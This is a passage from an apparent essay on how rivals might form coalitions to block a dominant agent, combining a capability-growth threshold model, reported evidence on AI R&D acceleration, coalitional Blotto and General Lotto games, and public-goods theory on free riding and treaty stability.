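A coalition that forms late must match a leader that has grown in the meantime. How much larger the coalition needs to be depends mostly on whether the leader has crossed the threshold.

If the same leader of 1.1 and its rivals of 0.5 grow separately, with α = 1, a merger needs three members at the start. When the leader reaches the threshold of 3, each rival has grown to about 0.93, so a merger needs four members, only one more than at the start.

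After that, the number of members a merger needs rises quickly. If β equals −0.3 above the threshold, a merger needs nine members when the leader's capability reaches 9, and 90 when it reaches 100. The rivals hardly grow during this time because the leader takes almost all the resources. Their capability would still be about 1.1 when the leader's became infinite.

ninjahawk measured the same effect for a single newcomer. At the moment the leader crossed the threshold, a newcomer needed three times the leader's original capability to displace it. About one unit of time later it needed 19 times as much, and after another unit 2,356 times. The post describes late entry as a realistic threat only before the threshold, and these numbers bear that out for coalitions as well, as long as the growth equation holds.

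New competitors can help before the threshold is reached. In the simulations, an incumbent survived 99 percent of the time when newcomers arrived at a rate of 0.01 per unit of time, but only 48 percent at a rate of 1 and never at a rate of about 6. Newcomers had random capabilities, so if enough arrived, one was likely to be stronger than the incumbent. This protects the other agents from a particular leader, but not from whichever agent replaces it.

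Keeping the leader away from other agents' resources can reduce its advantage without stopping it. ninjahawk gave two agents separate supplies, so neither could take from the other. The stronger one still ended up about 1,100 times as capable on average, compared with 265,000 times when both drew on the same supply. It could cross the threshold using only what it already had, so cutting it off from the other agent's resources would not have stopped it.

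### Three assumptions

Much of this depends on the assumption that capability is a single number, so that a more capable agent is better at everything that matters, including research, attracting resources and preventing others from catching up. Real agents can be ahead in one respect and behind in another. A company might have the best AI models but depend on a rival for chips, and an alliance far behind in research could still stop it by withholding chips. The model also adds the members' capabilities together when they merge, which real laboratories can't count on.

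The number's scale is also arbitrary, and the choice of scale changes β. Suppose scores on a test of AI models rise by 14 points every year. If S is the score itself, growth is constant and β is 1. If S instead doubles with every 14 points, growth is exponential and β is 0. The same history is therefore consistent with strongly diminishing returns or with none, and a third scale could make β negative.

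One popular scale rates a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that equal proportional increases in this horizon differ in difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A leader could therefore appear to speed up or slow down just by moving from one part of the scale to another.

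The second assumption is that as soon as an agent becomes a little more capable, its share of resources rises and everyone else's falls. In practice, data centers take years to plan and build, and contracts bind customers and suppliers for a while. These delays would slow the feedback that widens a leader's advantage, giving its rivals more time. They would also hurt a new coalition, which wouldn't get a larger share of chips on the day its members signed an agreement, so it would have to organize well before it needed the resources.

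Third, the members follow one sharing rule throughout, whereas real partners could renegotiate it as the race went on. They might divide resources equally until the leader came close, then switch to backing a champion, and later give the champion's surplus to the members who had fallen behind. The table shows that switching could change the outcome, since at α = 1 a coalition of four loses if it divides resources equally but wins if it agrees in time to back one member.

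They could also agree to slow down together, but the model excludes this because in the equations every resource is always in use. A growth limit that also applied to the leader would be a block in the ordinary sense, since nobody would cross the threshold.

### Evidence that AI progress is speeding up

If growth speeds up as agents become more capable, the record of AI progress should show signs of it. Langley looked for acceleration in data up to May 2026 and found none.

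A month earlier, Epoch AI had reported faster progress on three of four measures of AI capability. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the four measures and tested how well each curve predicted later results. The best fit for the three was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one about two to three times as steep for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The fourth measure, based on unusual programming tasks with few attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

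A new training method can double the speed of progress once without starting a runaway like the one in Langley's model, which requires each improvement to make the next one come faster. One of Epoch AI's eight candidates was a curve of this type, which goes to infinity on a particular date. It wasn't the best fit overall, but several accelerating curves did well on individual measures, so the data couldn't rule them out.

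By November 2026 the evidence for acceleration was stronger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at the AI company Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

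Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace of improvement, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyze the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. They tentatively attribute about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI itself, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Langley's equation describes this kind of feedback, in which capability raises its own growth rate.

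It still doesn't settle whether β is negative. If resources were constant and the percentage growth rate of S doubled while S rose tenfold, β would be about −0.3. If S rose a hundredfold instead, β would be about −0.15. The size of the feedback therefore depends on the choice of scale, but an acceleration that stopped after the growth rate doubled once wouldn't produce a runaway on any scale. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Whether it compounds is the same question as whether the leader has passed T.

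METR's November 20 report on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), time horizons doubled every four months in METR's original data, and the new report finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. That is extremely fast, but growth with a constant doubling time is only exponential, so Langley's β is zero if the horizon is taken as S.

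Progress also remains uneven. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from benchmark scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For an 80 percent success rate, the projections were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A leader may be improving quickly on tasks with checkable answers but be held back by other parts of research, which could determine when it reaches the threshold.

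For a blocking coalition, the leader's pace matters less than the difference between its pace and everyone else's. If all developers speed up equally, the same coalition remains large enough for longer. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. That could mean Anthropic is widening its lead, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR also suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others are. None of this shows that any company is near a decisive lead.

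The rivals may also find it hard to tell whether the agent's growth is speeding up. In the model, everyone knows each agent's capability at every moment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, and that the steeper trend is clear only when the unreleased models are included. A possible coalition partner outside the company would have seen only the public models.

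METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how long outsiders can wait to learn that a model may have crossed a threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of July 15 posed low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. Outsiders could read that judgment in November, almost four months later. In the example above, a merger that forms when the leader reaches the threshold needs only one more member than a merger that forms at the start. Rivals who learn of the crossing a few months later could need far more members than exist.

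## When pooling resources helps both allies

In the previous section's race, backing a champion worked much better than sharing equally, but the other members then depended on the champion's promises. Sometimes an ally can give resources away without repayment and still be better off, because the gift leads the adversary to move its forces away from the giver.

### Colonel Blotto and General Lotto

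In a Colonel Blotto game, two sides divide limited budgets among several contests, such as battlefields or markets. Whichever side puts more into a contest wins its whole value. A fixed plan loses to an opponent who guesses it, so both sides have to randomize, which makes the game hard to solve. The mathematician Émile Borel described the game in 1921, but the economist Brian Roberson solved it for unequal budgets and three or more equally valuable contests only in 2006 (Paarporn and Marden, *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2026).

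The General Lotto game is an easier variant, in which each side has to stay within its budget only on average. With ten or more contests, its results are close to those of Colonel Blotto. Suppose the contests have a total value of φ, one side has budget X and its opponent has budget A. If both play as well as they can, the side with X wins on average

φ × X/(2A) if X ≤ A, and

φ × (1 − A/(2X)) if X > A.

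Sides with equal budgets each win half the value. A side with half its opponent's budget still wins a quarter, because it can concentrate on a few contests and the opponent doesn't know which ones. A larger budget brings diminishing returns. A side with twice its opponent's budget wins three quarters of the value, and doubling its budget again raises that only to seven eighths.

*Coalitional Colonel Blotto Games with application to the economics of alliances* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2008) adds a third player. Two allies face the same adversary, each on its own set of contests. One ally may first transfer budget to the other. The adversary sees the transfer and divides its own budget between the two fronts, and then each ally plays a separate game against the forces sent to its front. Neither ally cares what happens on the other's front, and neither can enforce any payment afterwards. These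 assumptions remove the usual reasons for helping an ally, so a transfer benefits the giver only if it improves the giver's result on its own front.

### How a gift can help the giver

*Forming Alliances in the Fog of War* (Hakobyan, Shah and Marden, 2026) gives an example in which the poorer ally has a budget of 0.4 and contests worth 12, the richer ally has 1.2 and contests worth 10, and the adversary has 1. If neither ally gives the other any of its budget, the adversary does best by sending 0.76 against the poorer ally and 0.24 against the richer one. The poorer ally then wins 3.16 on average and the richer ally 9.00.

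Now the richer ally gives 0.2 to the poorer ally, leaving the poorer ally with 0.6 and the richer ally with 1.0. The adversary responds by sending 0.85 against the poorer ally and only 0.15 against the richer one. The poorer ally's winnings rise to 4.24 and the richer ally's to 9.24.

If the adversary had kept its old split, the giver's winnings would have fallen to 8.79. The adversary's move adds about 0.45 to that, which is more than the giver lost by making the gift. The poorer ally faces a larger force than before, but its bigger budget outweighs this.

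The adversary shifts its forces because of diminishing returns. Before the gift, it outmatched the poorer ally by so much that extra force there gained it little. At the best split, additional force was worth 4.17 per unit on both fronts. If the adversary kept that split after the gift, additional force would be worth 6.25 per unit against the poorer ally, now a stronger opponent, and 5 against the giver. It therefore moves forces toward the poorer ally until the two returns are equal again.

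The gift leaves the allies' combined budget at 1.6, so the sums used earlier to measure a coalition's strength would not change. But it reduces the adversary's expected winnings from 9.84 to 8.51 out of 22. Without the gift, the poorer ally would need about 0.19 of new budget from outside to achieve the same reduction. In this case, sharing reduces the adversary's winnings roughly as much as adding a third member with about half the poorer ally's budget.

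The effect depends on the size of the gift. The other rows of this table follow from the same formulas.

| Gift | Adversary's force against the poorer ally | Adversary's force against the giver | Poorer ally wins | Giver wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 3.16 | 9.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 4.24 | 9.24 |
| 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 4.83 | 9.27 |
| 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 5.83 | 9.16 |
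| 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 10.16 | 4.83 |

The giver does best with a gift of about 0.30. Its payoff drops sharply when the gift exceeds about 0.47, because the giver then has less budget per unit of value it defends than its ally does, so the adversary turns most of its force on the giver.

Unfortunately, the allies' joint winnings are highest at the same gift size where the giver's own winnings can drop sharply. Kovenock and Roberson prove that allies who could make binding promises to share their winnings would divide their combined budget in proportion to the value of their contests. Here, that division gives them budgets of 0.87 and 0.73, which requires a gift of 0.47 and raises their joint winnings to about 15.1. At exactly this gift size, the adversary has many equally good ways to split its forces, and the giver could win anything from 5.0 to 9.1. Without a promise of compensation, a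 sensible giver would give much less than 0.47.

### When a mutually beneficial gift exists

Kovenock and Roberson (2012), in the journal version of the same paper, give exact conditions. Let the allies have budgets X₁ and X₂ and contests worth φ₁ and φ₂, and let the adversary have budget A. Number the allies so that ally 2 has at least as much budget per unit of value, which means X₂/φ₂ ≥ X₁/φ₁. Any gift that helps both then goes from ally 2 to ally 1. Whether one exists depends on how A compares with

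F = √(φ₁X₁X₂/φ₂).

**If A ≤ F**, no gift helps both allies. Except when the two ratios are equal, the adversary already sends all its resources against ally 1, so ally 2 wins all its contests and has nothing to gain.

**If F < A ≤ F + X₂**, a gift can help both exactly when

(X₁ + X₂)/A > 2√(φ₂X₁/(φ₁X₂)).

**If A > F + X₂**, the adversary can outmatch both allies at once, and a gift can help both exactly when

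1 − X₁/X₂ > 2√(φ₂X₁/(φ₁X₂)).

In the example, F is 0.76 and F + X₂ is 1.96, so the middle condition applies. The left side is 1.6 and the right side is 1.05, so some gift helps both allies.

A gift can help both allies only if they are unequal enough. If both have the same budget per unit of value, no gift can help both, because their joint winnings are already as high as they can be. If they differ only a little, the giver's direct loss is usually larger than what it gains from the adversary's move. The poorer ally would always accept a gift, so a gift fails only when the richer one is unwilling to give. The required inequality is greatest against an overwhelming adversary. In that case, with contests worth 12 and 10, the giver must have more than about 5.1 times its ally's budget.

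In the running example, the richer ally has a larger budget than the adversary, so the adversary isn't a dominant agent. With the allies' budgets unchanged, a gift can help both as long as the adversary's budget is between 0.76 and 1.52. But the giver benefits less as the adversary gets stronger. Against an adversary with a budget of 1.3, the best gift raises the giver's winnings by only about 0.04, compared with 0.28 against an adversary with a budget of 1.

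When the allies are more unequal, a transfer between them can help both even if the adversary is the strongest of the three. Suppose the allies have 0.1 and 0.9, the adversary has 1, and the contests are the same as before. If the richer ally gives 0.13 to the poorer one, the poorer ally's winnings rise from 1.83 to 2.99 and the giver's from 6.27 to 6.50. This seems the most relevant case for a blocking coalition, where the leader faces one strong rival close behind it and a much weaker one that it can beat with few resources.

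The adversary must also see the transfer before it divides its forces. If it has already committed them, or decides at the same time as the allies, the giver simply loses what it gave away. Allies should therefore make the transfer publicly. Kovenock and Roberson think the adversary will often be able to respond, because transfers between countries take negotiation and often a public announcement, while a single country can move its own troops fairly quickly.

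The paper's historical example is American aid to the Soviet Union under the Lend-Lease Act of 1941, which it puts at $9 billion to $11 billion over four years. It cites some historical support for the view that the United States expected no repayment. The aid went in the direction the model predicts, but this is weak evidence for the mechanism. The United States cared a good deal about who won on the eastern front, so it had reason enough to send aid even if Germany had never moved a division in response.

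### Losses in transfer

Resources often shrink on the way to an ally, through transport losses, tariffs or equipment that the recipient can't use well. Shah, Paarporn and Marden (2024), in *Inefficient Alliance Formation in Coalitional Blotto Games*, let only a fraction f of each gift arrive. With the adversary's budget set to 1, their Theorem 1 requires f to be greater than the smaller of

2√(φ₂X₁/(φ₁X₂³)) − X₁/X₂ and 2√(φ₂X₁/(φ₁X₂)) + X₁/X₂.

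The adversary must also have some force left for the giver's front, as before. (The printed theorem has this inequality the wrong way round, which the paper's own example shows.)

In the running example, more than about 54.5 percent of the gift has to arrive. If three quarters of a gift of 0.2 arrives, the poorer ally still wins 4.06 and the giver wins 9.06, slightly more than the 9.00 it wins without giving. If only half arrives, the giver's winnings fall to 8.87.

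Theorem 2 of the same paper shows that some gift raises the pair's joint winnings as long as more than about 11 percent of it arrives. When between 11 and 54.5 percent arrives, sharing would weaken the adversary but leave the giver worse off unless its ally compensated it. A coalition whose members can't rely on being compensated would miss all of these opportunities.

### Exchanging contests

Allies can also transfer contests to each other. A political party might leave some districts to its ally, for example. Shah and Marden (2024), in *Battlefield Transfers in Coalitional Blotto Games*, prove that in almost every game, allies who can transfer both contests and budgets can make a deal that benefits them both. The exceptions form a set of measure zero, so a game with randomly chosen budgets and values has no chance of being one.

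In their example, with contest values multiplied by ten, one ally has a budget of 0.6 and contests worth 10, the other has a budget of 1.0 and contests worth 12, and the adversary has a budget of 1. Transferring only budget or only contests cannot help both allies. But if the poorer ally hands over contests worth 1 in return for 0.05 of budget, its winnings rise from 4.24 to 4.47, and the richer ally's rise from 10.24 to 10.63.

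Allies who care only about their total winnings don't need both kinds of transfer. In *Alliance Mechanisms in General Lotto Games*, Shah and Marden (2026) prove that the maximum joint winnings are the same whether allies transfer budget, contests or both. In the running example, the allies could reach 15.1 either with the gift of 0.47 or by moving contests worth 6.5 from the poorer ally to the richer one. The choice affects only how the winnings are divided, but if the allies can't compensate each other, whether they make the deal depends on that division.

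The adversary's response, which can make a gift between allies worthwhile, can also give an ally a reason to hurt its partner. Paarporn and Marden report that a player never gains by throwing away budget, but sometimes gains by surrendering contests to the adversary. Suppose both allies have a budget of 1.2, the adversary has 1, and the first ally's contests are worth 12 and the second's 10. The adversary spends its whole budget against the first ally, who wins 7, while the second wins all 10. If the first ally surrenders contests worth 2.1, the adversary attacks the second instead. The first ally then keeps the remaining 9.9, the second's winnings drop to 5.8, and the adversary's rise from 5 to 6.3.

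### Uncertainty about budgets

So far everyone has known everyone's budget. Hakobyan and colleagues suppose that the allies know a budget only to within a certain percentage, while the adversary knows everything. They call a gift robust if it benefits both allies for every budget they consider possible.

In the running example, their Theorem 3 implies that a robust gift exists if the allies' error about the adversary's budget is below about 24 percent. Their Theorem 5 gives a much higher limit, about 74 percent, for the allies' errors about each other's budgets. The poorer ally also learns from the offer itself, since the richer one would make it only if it expected to remain better supplied afterwards.

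The 24 percent limit is less serious than it sounds, because it comes from the possibility that the adversary is weaker than the allies think. An adversary with less than 0.76 would send everything against the poorer ally. The richer ally would then win all its contests with or without a modest gift, so giving would neither help nor hurt it. An adversary stronger than expected is more dangerous. The gift of 0.2 leaves the giver worse off if the adversary has more than about 1.30, and any gift does so if the adversary has more than 1.52.

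Large gifts are riskier when the giver misjudges its ally's budget. Suppose the poorer ally has 0.5, but the richer one believes it has 0.4 and gives it 0.45. The giver expects the gift to stop short of the cliff, but it goes over. The giver wins 4.87, but would have won 9.37 by giving nothing.

Hakobyan and colleagues also prove that for any error below 100 percent, some games have a robust gift. They conclude that an alliance is worth considering even with almost no information about the other budgets. That seems too optimistic, because such games become quite unusual as the error grows. When the contests are worth 12 and 10, for example, a gift can survive a 90 percent error about the adversary's budget only if the poorer ally has less than a tenth of that budget.

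### What the model leaves out

The model has only two allies, so it can't show how many members a blocking coalition needs. *Strategic Coalitions in Networked Contest Games* (Díaz-García, Bullo and Marden, 2024) extends the idea to networks of players. It also changes the winning rule so that a side's chance of winning a contest equals its share of the resources spent there. Gifts can still help the giver. In one example, an ally with a budget of 6 gives 1 to an ally that has only 1, while their common enemy has 6. The enemy then spends 0.38 against the giver instead of 0.80, and the giver's winnings rise from 1.77 to 1.86.

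Their main theorem covers any two players connected through a chain of conflicts with others, even if the two are also fighting each other. For any such pair, a gift benefits both under some choice of budgets and values. The effect therefore doesn't depend on having exactly two allies or on the winner-takes-all rule, but the theorem doesn't show that it is common in large coalitions.

The model also leaves out betrayal. An ally can't use a gift against the giver, and the two never compete over what they win. Results are much less favorable when allies have to fight over a single prize after beating their opponent. *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests* (Konishi and Pan, 2021) reports that Esteban and Sákovics showed in 2003 that no alliance forms in a three-person game of this kind if one ally's effort is a perfect substitute for another's. Konishi and Pan find that efforts which complement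 each other too strongly also prevent any meaningful alliance.

Finally, the game has no threshold that ends it, so any small reduction in the adversary's winnings is worth only a little. If the adversary needed 9 of the 22 points to become unstoppable, the gift of 0.2 would lower its average winnings from above 9 to below 9, which could matter far more to the giver than the 0.24 the giver gains directly. But an average below the threshold doesn't guarantee a block, and players would use different strategies if only the threshold mattered. Even for the simplest threshold rule, in which a side must win a majority of the contests, Paarporn and Marden report that researchers have found exact strategies only for games with three contests.

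A threshold would also change the allies' incentives. In this model each ally defends only its own contests, so neither can rely on the other's defense. If stopping the adversary anywhere protected everyone, an ally could keep its budget and hope that another ally made the gift.

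## Who pays for the block

A successful block protects everyone the dominant agent threatened, including those who did nothing to stop it. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good. Each beneficiary would rather free ride, letting others provide the good, so a group easily strong enough to stop the dominant agent may do nothing.

The economist Mancur Olson set out the problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In a large group, one member's contribution hardly changes the outcome, but that member bears its full cost. So a self-interested member keeps its money, even if it would gladly pay its share to get the good. Olson concluded that large groups serve their common interests worse than small ones, unless they can give contributors something that free riders don't get. The main exception is a group in which one member values the good enough to pay for all of it.

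Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) concluded in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* that military allies spend too little in total and that the larger ones pay more than their proportional share. A simple example shows both results. Suppose the same forces protect two allies, and each unit of force costs 1. When they have Q units, one more is worth 10/Q to the large ally and 4/Q to the small one. The large ally buys 10 units, at which point another is worth no more to it than it costs. The small ally buys nothing, because an eleventh unit is worth only 0.4 to it. The large ally gets about 71 percent of the benefit but pays the whole cost, and the two have 10 units when 14 would be best for them jointly.

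Data from NATO and the United Nations supported the theory in 1966, but Kwon (1998), in *Retests on the Theory of Collective Action*, found that by the 1970s economic size no longer predicted what countries contributed to international organizations. Kwon suggests that the large industrialized countries had come to feel less incentive to contribute.

Oliver and Marwell qualify Olson's claim about large groups in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988). They argue that the effect of group size depends on how the cost of the good changes with the number of people who share it. If the cost rises with their number, larger groups act less often. If it stays about the same, larger groups should act more often, because they are more likely to include a few people with enough interest and resources to provide the good. The cost of blocking a dominant agent often stays about the same.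 Defeating an army, for example, costs roughly the same whether five countries or fifty would be safer afterwards.

### When three of five must pay

Many blocks fail completely unless enough agents take part, which changes the incentives. *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) analyzes a game of this type. Each of n agents decides whether to pay a cost c. If at least k of them pay, everyone receives a benefit b. If fewer pay, nobody benefits and, in the basic version, the payers get no refund.

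Paying makes a difference to an agent only if exactly k − 1 of the others pay. If each of them pays with probability p, contributing is worthwhile when

b × C(n−1, k−1) × p^(k−1) × (1−p)^(n−k) > c,

where C(n−1, k−1) is the number of ways to pick k − 1 of the other agents. Everything after b on the left is the chance of being pivotal.

Suppose five agents face a leader, and three contributions are enough to stop it. The block is worth 10 to each agent, contributing costs 2, and each agent contributes independently with probability p. An agent's contribution changes the outcome only if exactly two of the other four contribute, so the agent is indifferent between contributing and not contributing when 10 × 6p²(1−p)² = 2, which gives p ≈ 0.24 or p ≈ 0.76. Both are equilibria, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its own behavior alone. The block succeeds 9 percent of the time in the first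 equilibrium and 91 percent in the second.

There are also equilibria without randomness. In some, exactly three agents contribute. Each of them would save 2 but lose 10 by not contributing, and the other two have no reason to contribute because the block already succeeds. In another, nobody contributes, because a single contribution would be wasted.

| Equilibrium | Chance that the block succeeds | Average payoff |
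| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody contributes | 0% | 0 |
| Each contributes with probability 0.24 | 9% | 0.5 |
| Each contributes with probability 0.76 | 91% | 7.5 |
| Exactly three contribute | 100% | 8.8 |

So the same five agents, with the same costs and benefits, may be certain to stop the leader or certain to fail, depending on what they expect of one another. The equilibrium at 0.24 is a tipping point. If each agent expects the others to contribute slightly more often than that, its chance of being pivotal rises and it wants to contribute too, whereas if it expects them to contribute slightly less often, it wants to stop contributing.

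Random contribution is harder to sustain in larger groups. With 20 agents and 12 contributions needed, the same proportion as before, an agent's chance of being pivotal is at most about 18 percent. Contributing then raises an agent's expected benefit by at most about 1.8 (18 percent of 10), less than the cost of 2, so the two equilibria in which all agents randomize with the same probability no longer exist. Palfrey and Rosenthal prove that mixed equilibria disappear in this way as the number of players grows.

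A refund helps. If the five agents get their money back whenever fewer than three contribute, the equilibrium at 0.24 disappears and the one at 0.76 moves up slightly, to 0.77. It is still possible that nobody contributes, but an agent who pledges alone now loses nothing. Money is easy to refund, and a promise to join an embargo can depend on enough others joining, but military effort can't be refunded once soldiers have fought.

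### Naming the contributors

The best outcome in the table requires the agents to know which three of them will pay. The two who don't pay get 10 and the three who do get 8, so each agent would prefer to be one of the two. But once the group has chosen the three, each of them knows that the block will fail unless it pays.

Van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes (1983), in *The Minimal Contributing Set as a Solution to Public Goods Problems*, tested this with small groups playing for real money. Each person could contribute a fixed sum, and the whole group received money if at least a specified number did. Rapoport (1985), in *Provision of Public Goods and the MCS Experimental Paradigm*, describes the choices as private, so a person could promise one thing and do another.

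Groups that could talk beforehand worked out how many contributors they needed and agreed on who would contribute. All of them obtained the benefit, with almost no waste. Groups that couldn't talk failed 35 percent of the time. Slightly more than half of those that succeeded had too many contributors, so fewer than a third of the groups that couldn't talk got the number exactly right.

Van de Kragt and colleagues call the named contributors a minimal contributing set. The equivalent in a block is a minimal blocking coalition whose members are identified in advance. The experimenters attribute the set's success to "criticalness", meaning that all the members know every one of them is needed, so each can reasonably expect the others to contribute. They also report that naming the contributors reduced the conflict and risk people felt. Whether contributing is the best choice still depends on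 what the others do, because one person's failure wastes everybody else's money, and the experimenters expect unreasonable people to be a bigger problem in bigger groups. The experiment is good evidence that small groups with a clear target can organize themselves, but much weaker evidence about governments or companies that doubt each other's promises and stand to lose far more.

Adding a reserve member makes the block more reliable but can weaken each member's incentive to contribute. Suppose each of the three contributors is 95 percent likely to deliver. All three deliver 86 percent of the time, and a fourth contributor would raise the chance of success to 99 percent. But each member's contribution would then decide the outcome only if exactly two of the other three delivered, which happens about 14 percent of the time. Contributing would therefore be worth only about 1.4 to each member,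 less than the cost of 2. The group would have to reward the reserve member, and probably the others as well. Naming exactly three contributors is also risky, because the dominant agent then knows whom to bribe.

The method also requires the agents to know how many contributions are enough. Suppose they think the number needed is equally likely to be two, three or four. An extra contributor then has at most a one in three chance of deciding whether the block succeeds. If the block is worth 10, that chance is worth up to 3.3, so four agents can agree to contribute and be sure of success. If the block is worth only 5, the chance is worth at most 1.7 and nobody contributes, although three agents would have contributed if they had known that three were enough. Uncertainty about the leader's strength can therefore enlarge the coalition when agents fear the leader a great deal, but prevent it from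 forming when they fear the leader less.

### The smallest coalition worth joining

In many efforts to hold back a leader, each additional member makes the leader a bit weaker and everyone benefits a bit more, with no single point at which the effort succeeds. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, studied choices like this, in which each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if all cooperated.

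Schelling defines the smallest viable coalition as the smallest group whose members do better by cooperating, even if nobody else does, than they would if nobody cooperated at all. Outsiders do better still, and the members may resent them.

One of Schelling's examples is a lighthouse paid for by shipowners. If it costs 100 and is worth 12 to each owner, nine owners can split the cost and still benefit, no matter how many others use the light without paying. Another is a harbor that clogs when more than 40 vessels use it at once. Coalition members agree to operate only a third of the time. With 100 owners, 90 members put 30 vessels in the harbor at a time, and the 10 outsiders bring the total to 40. With 120 owners, all of them have to join, because even one outsider would push the number above 40.

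As long as bystanders stay neutral, a military defense works if the members have enough resources to do the job, no matter how many others benefit. In an embargo, each outsider who keeps selling chips or oil to the leader undoes some of what the members achieve by giving up their own sales, so the smallest viable coalition grows with the number of sellers. The blockers therefore have good reason to choose a method that free riders can't undermine, even if it takes more resources.

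Schelling also shows that a coalition can be too large. When it has many more members than it needs, outsiders may already get so much of the benefit that they would gain nothing by forming a second coalition. The first coalition could threaten to disband unless the outsiders joined, but carrying out the threat would hurt its own members too.

### Why treaties stay small

A viable coalition benefits its members as a group, but each of them might gain by leaving if the others carried on. The economist Scott Barrett (1994) used two models of environmental treaties to study which agreements can survive this temptation without a court or government to enforce them. He concluded that these self-enforcing agreements can do little when many countries share a resource.

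The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization gives a numerical example of Barrett's approach, in which ten identical countries decide how much pollution to cut. Without a treaty, their total benefit is 38,000. If all ten cooperated, it would be 200,000. But a treaty is stable only if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join, and the largest stable treaty has three members. A fourth country would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out. With three members, the total benefit is 57,200, so the treaty achieves only about 12 percent of the possible improvement.

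A simpler model in Barrett (1998), *A Theory of International Cooperation*, shows where the limit comes from. Each country that cooperates gives up 4 and adds 3 to the payoff of all five countries, including its own. A country cooperating alone would lose 1, but two would each gain 2, so two is the smallest viable coalition. It is also the only stable one. If either member left, the other would stop cooperating and both would get nothing. A third country would get 5 by joining, less than the 6 it gets as an outsider. The five countries therefore get 22 in total, compared with 55 if they all cooperated.

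If cooperating costs 14 instead of 4, four countries can no longer gain by cooperating, since each would receive 12 and pay 14. All five can, because each would receive 15. Every country is now pivotal, so all five sign. But each gains only 1, for a total of 5, compared with 22 when cooperating cost 4 and only two countries signed. In Barrett's model, large stable treaties are possible only when there isn't much to gain from them.

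This result is discouraging for a coalition against a dominant agent, because the gain from stopping one may be enormous, but it doesn't apply in the same way when the block has a sharp threshold. In Barrett's example, a large gain makes it safe to leave because the remaining members still find cooperation worthwhile. If a block needs three contributors and one leaves, the remaining two can't stop the leader. Each of the three therefore has more to lose by leaving when the block is worth more.

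Free riding returns if another agent can replace a member who leaves. In the game with five agents, either of the two bystanders would contribute 2 to save a block worth 10, so a contributor might withdraw, expecting one of them to step in. Barrett describes joining a treaty as a game of chicken, in which each country would rather stay out but would join if too few others did. A contributor is less likely to withdraw if it knows there is no time to replace it.

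A treaty can make its members' dependence on one another explicit by taking effect only after a set number of countries ratify it. This requirement works much like the refund in the threshold game. Barrett points out that most treaties end up with more parties than the minimum, and suggests that the requirement usually serves to coordinate countries rather than to deter free riding.

Nearly every country joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. Its members threatened to restrict trade with countries outside it. Barrett credits this threat with deterring free riders, though rich countries also had strong reasons to ban the chemicals even if no one else did. A blocking coalition can't keep outsiders from benefiting from the leader's defeat, but it could similarly reserve trade or defense guarantees for its members.

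### Sharing the cost of deterrence

Real allies can also decide how much each will contribute and compensate those who do more. In *Core Formation in Asymmetric Deterring Groups*, a University of Chicago master's thesis, Melin (2022) asks whether a group trying to deter an attacker has a core, which here means a way to share its costs that gives no subgroup a reason to leave.

Each member promises to retaliate with some amount of force, x, if the attack happens. The chance of an attack is e^(−X), where X is the total force promised, so it falls as members promise more but never reaches zero. If an attack happens, a member loses a fixed amount, c, plus r(e^(x/r) − 1) from carrying out its promise. A member with a higher r loses less by retaliating with the same force. Members lose nothing by promising if no attack happens.

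Melin's main negative result is that no group of four or more identical members has a core. The following example, calculated from the thesis's formulas, shows why. It has four members, each with c = 2 and r = 0.2. Coalition members choose the force that is best for them jointly, and everyone else chooses alone.

| Members in the coalition | Chance of attack | Expected loss of a member | Expected loss of an outsider |
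| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52% | – | 1.18 |
| 2 | 35% | 1.06 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 18% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 6% | 0.51 | – |

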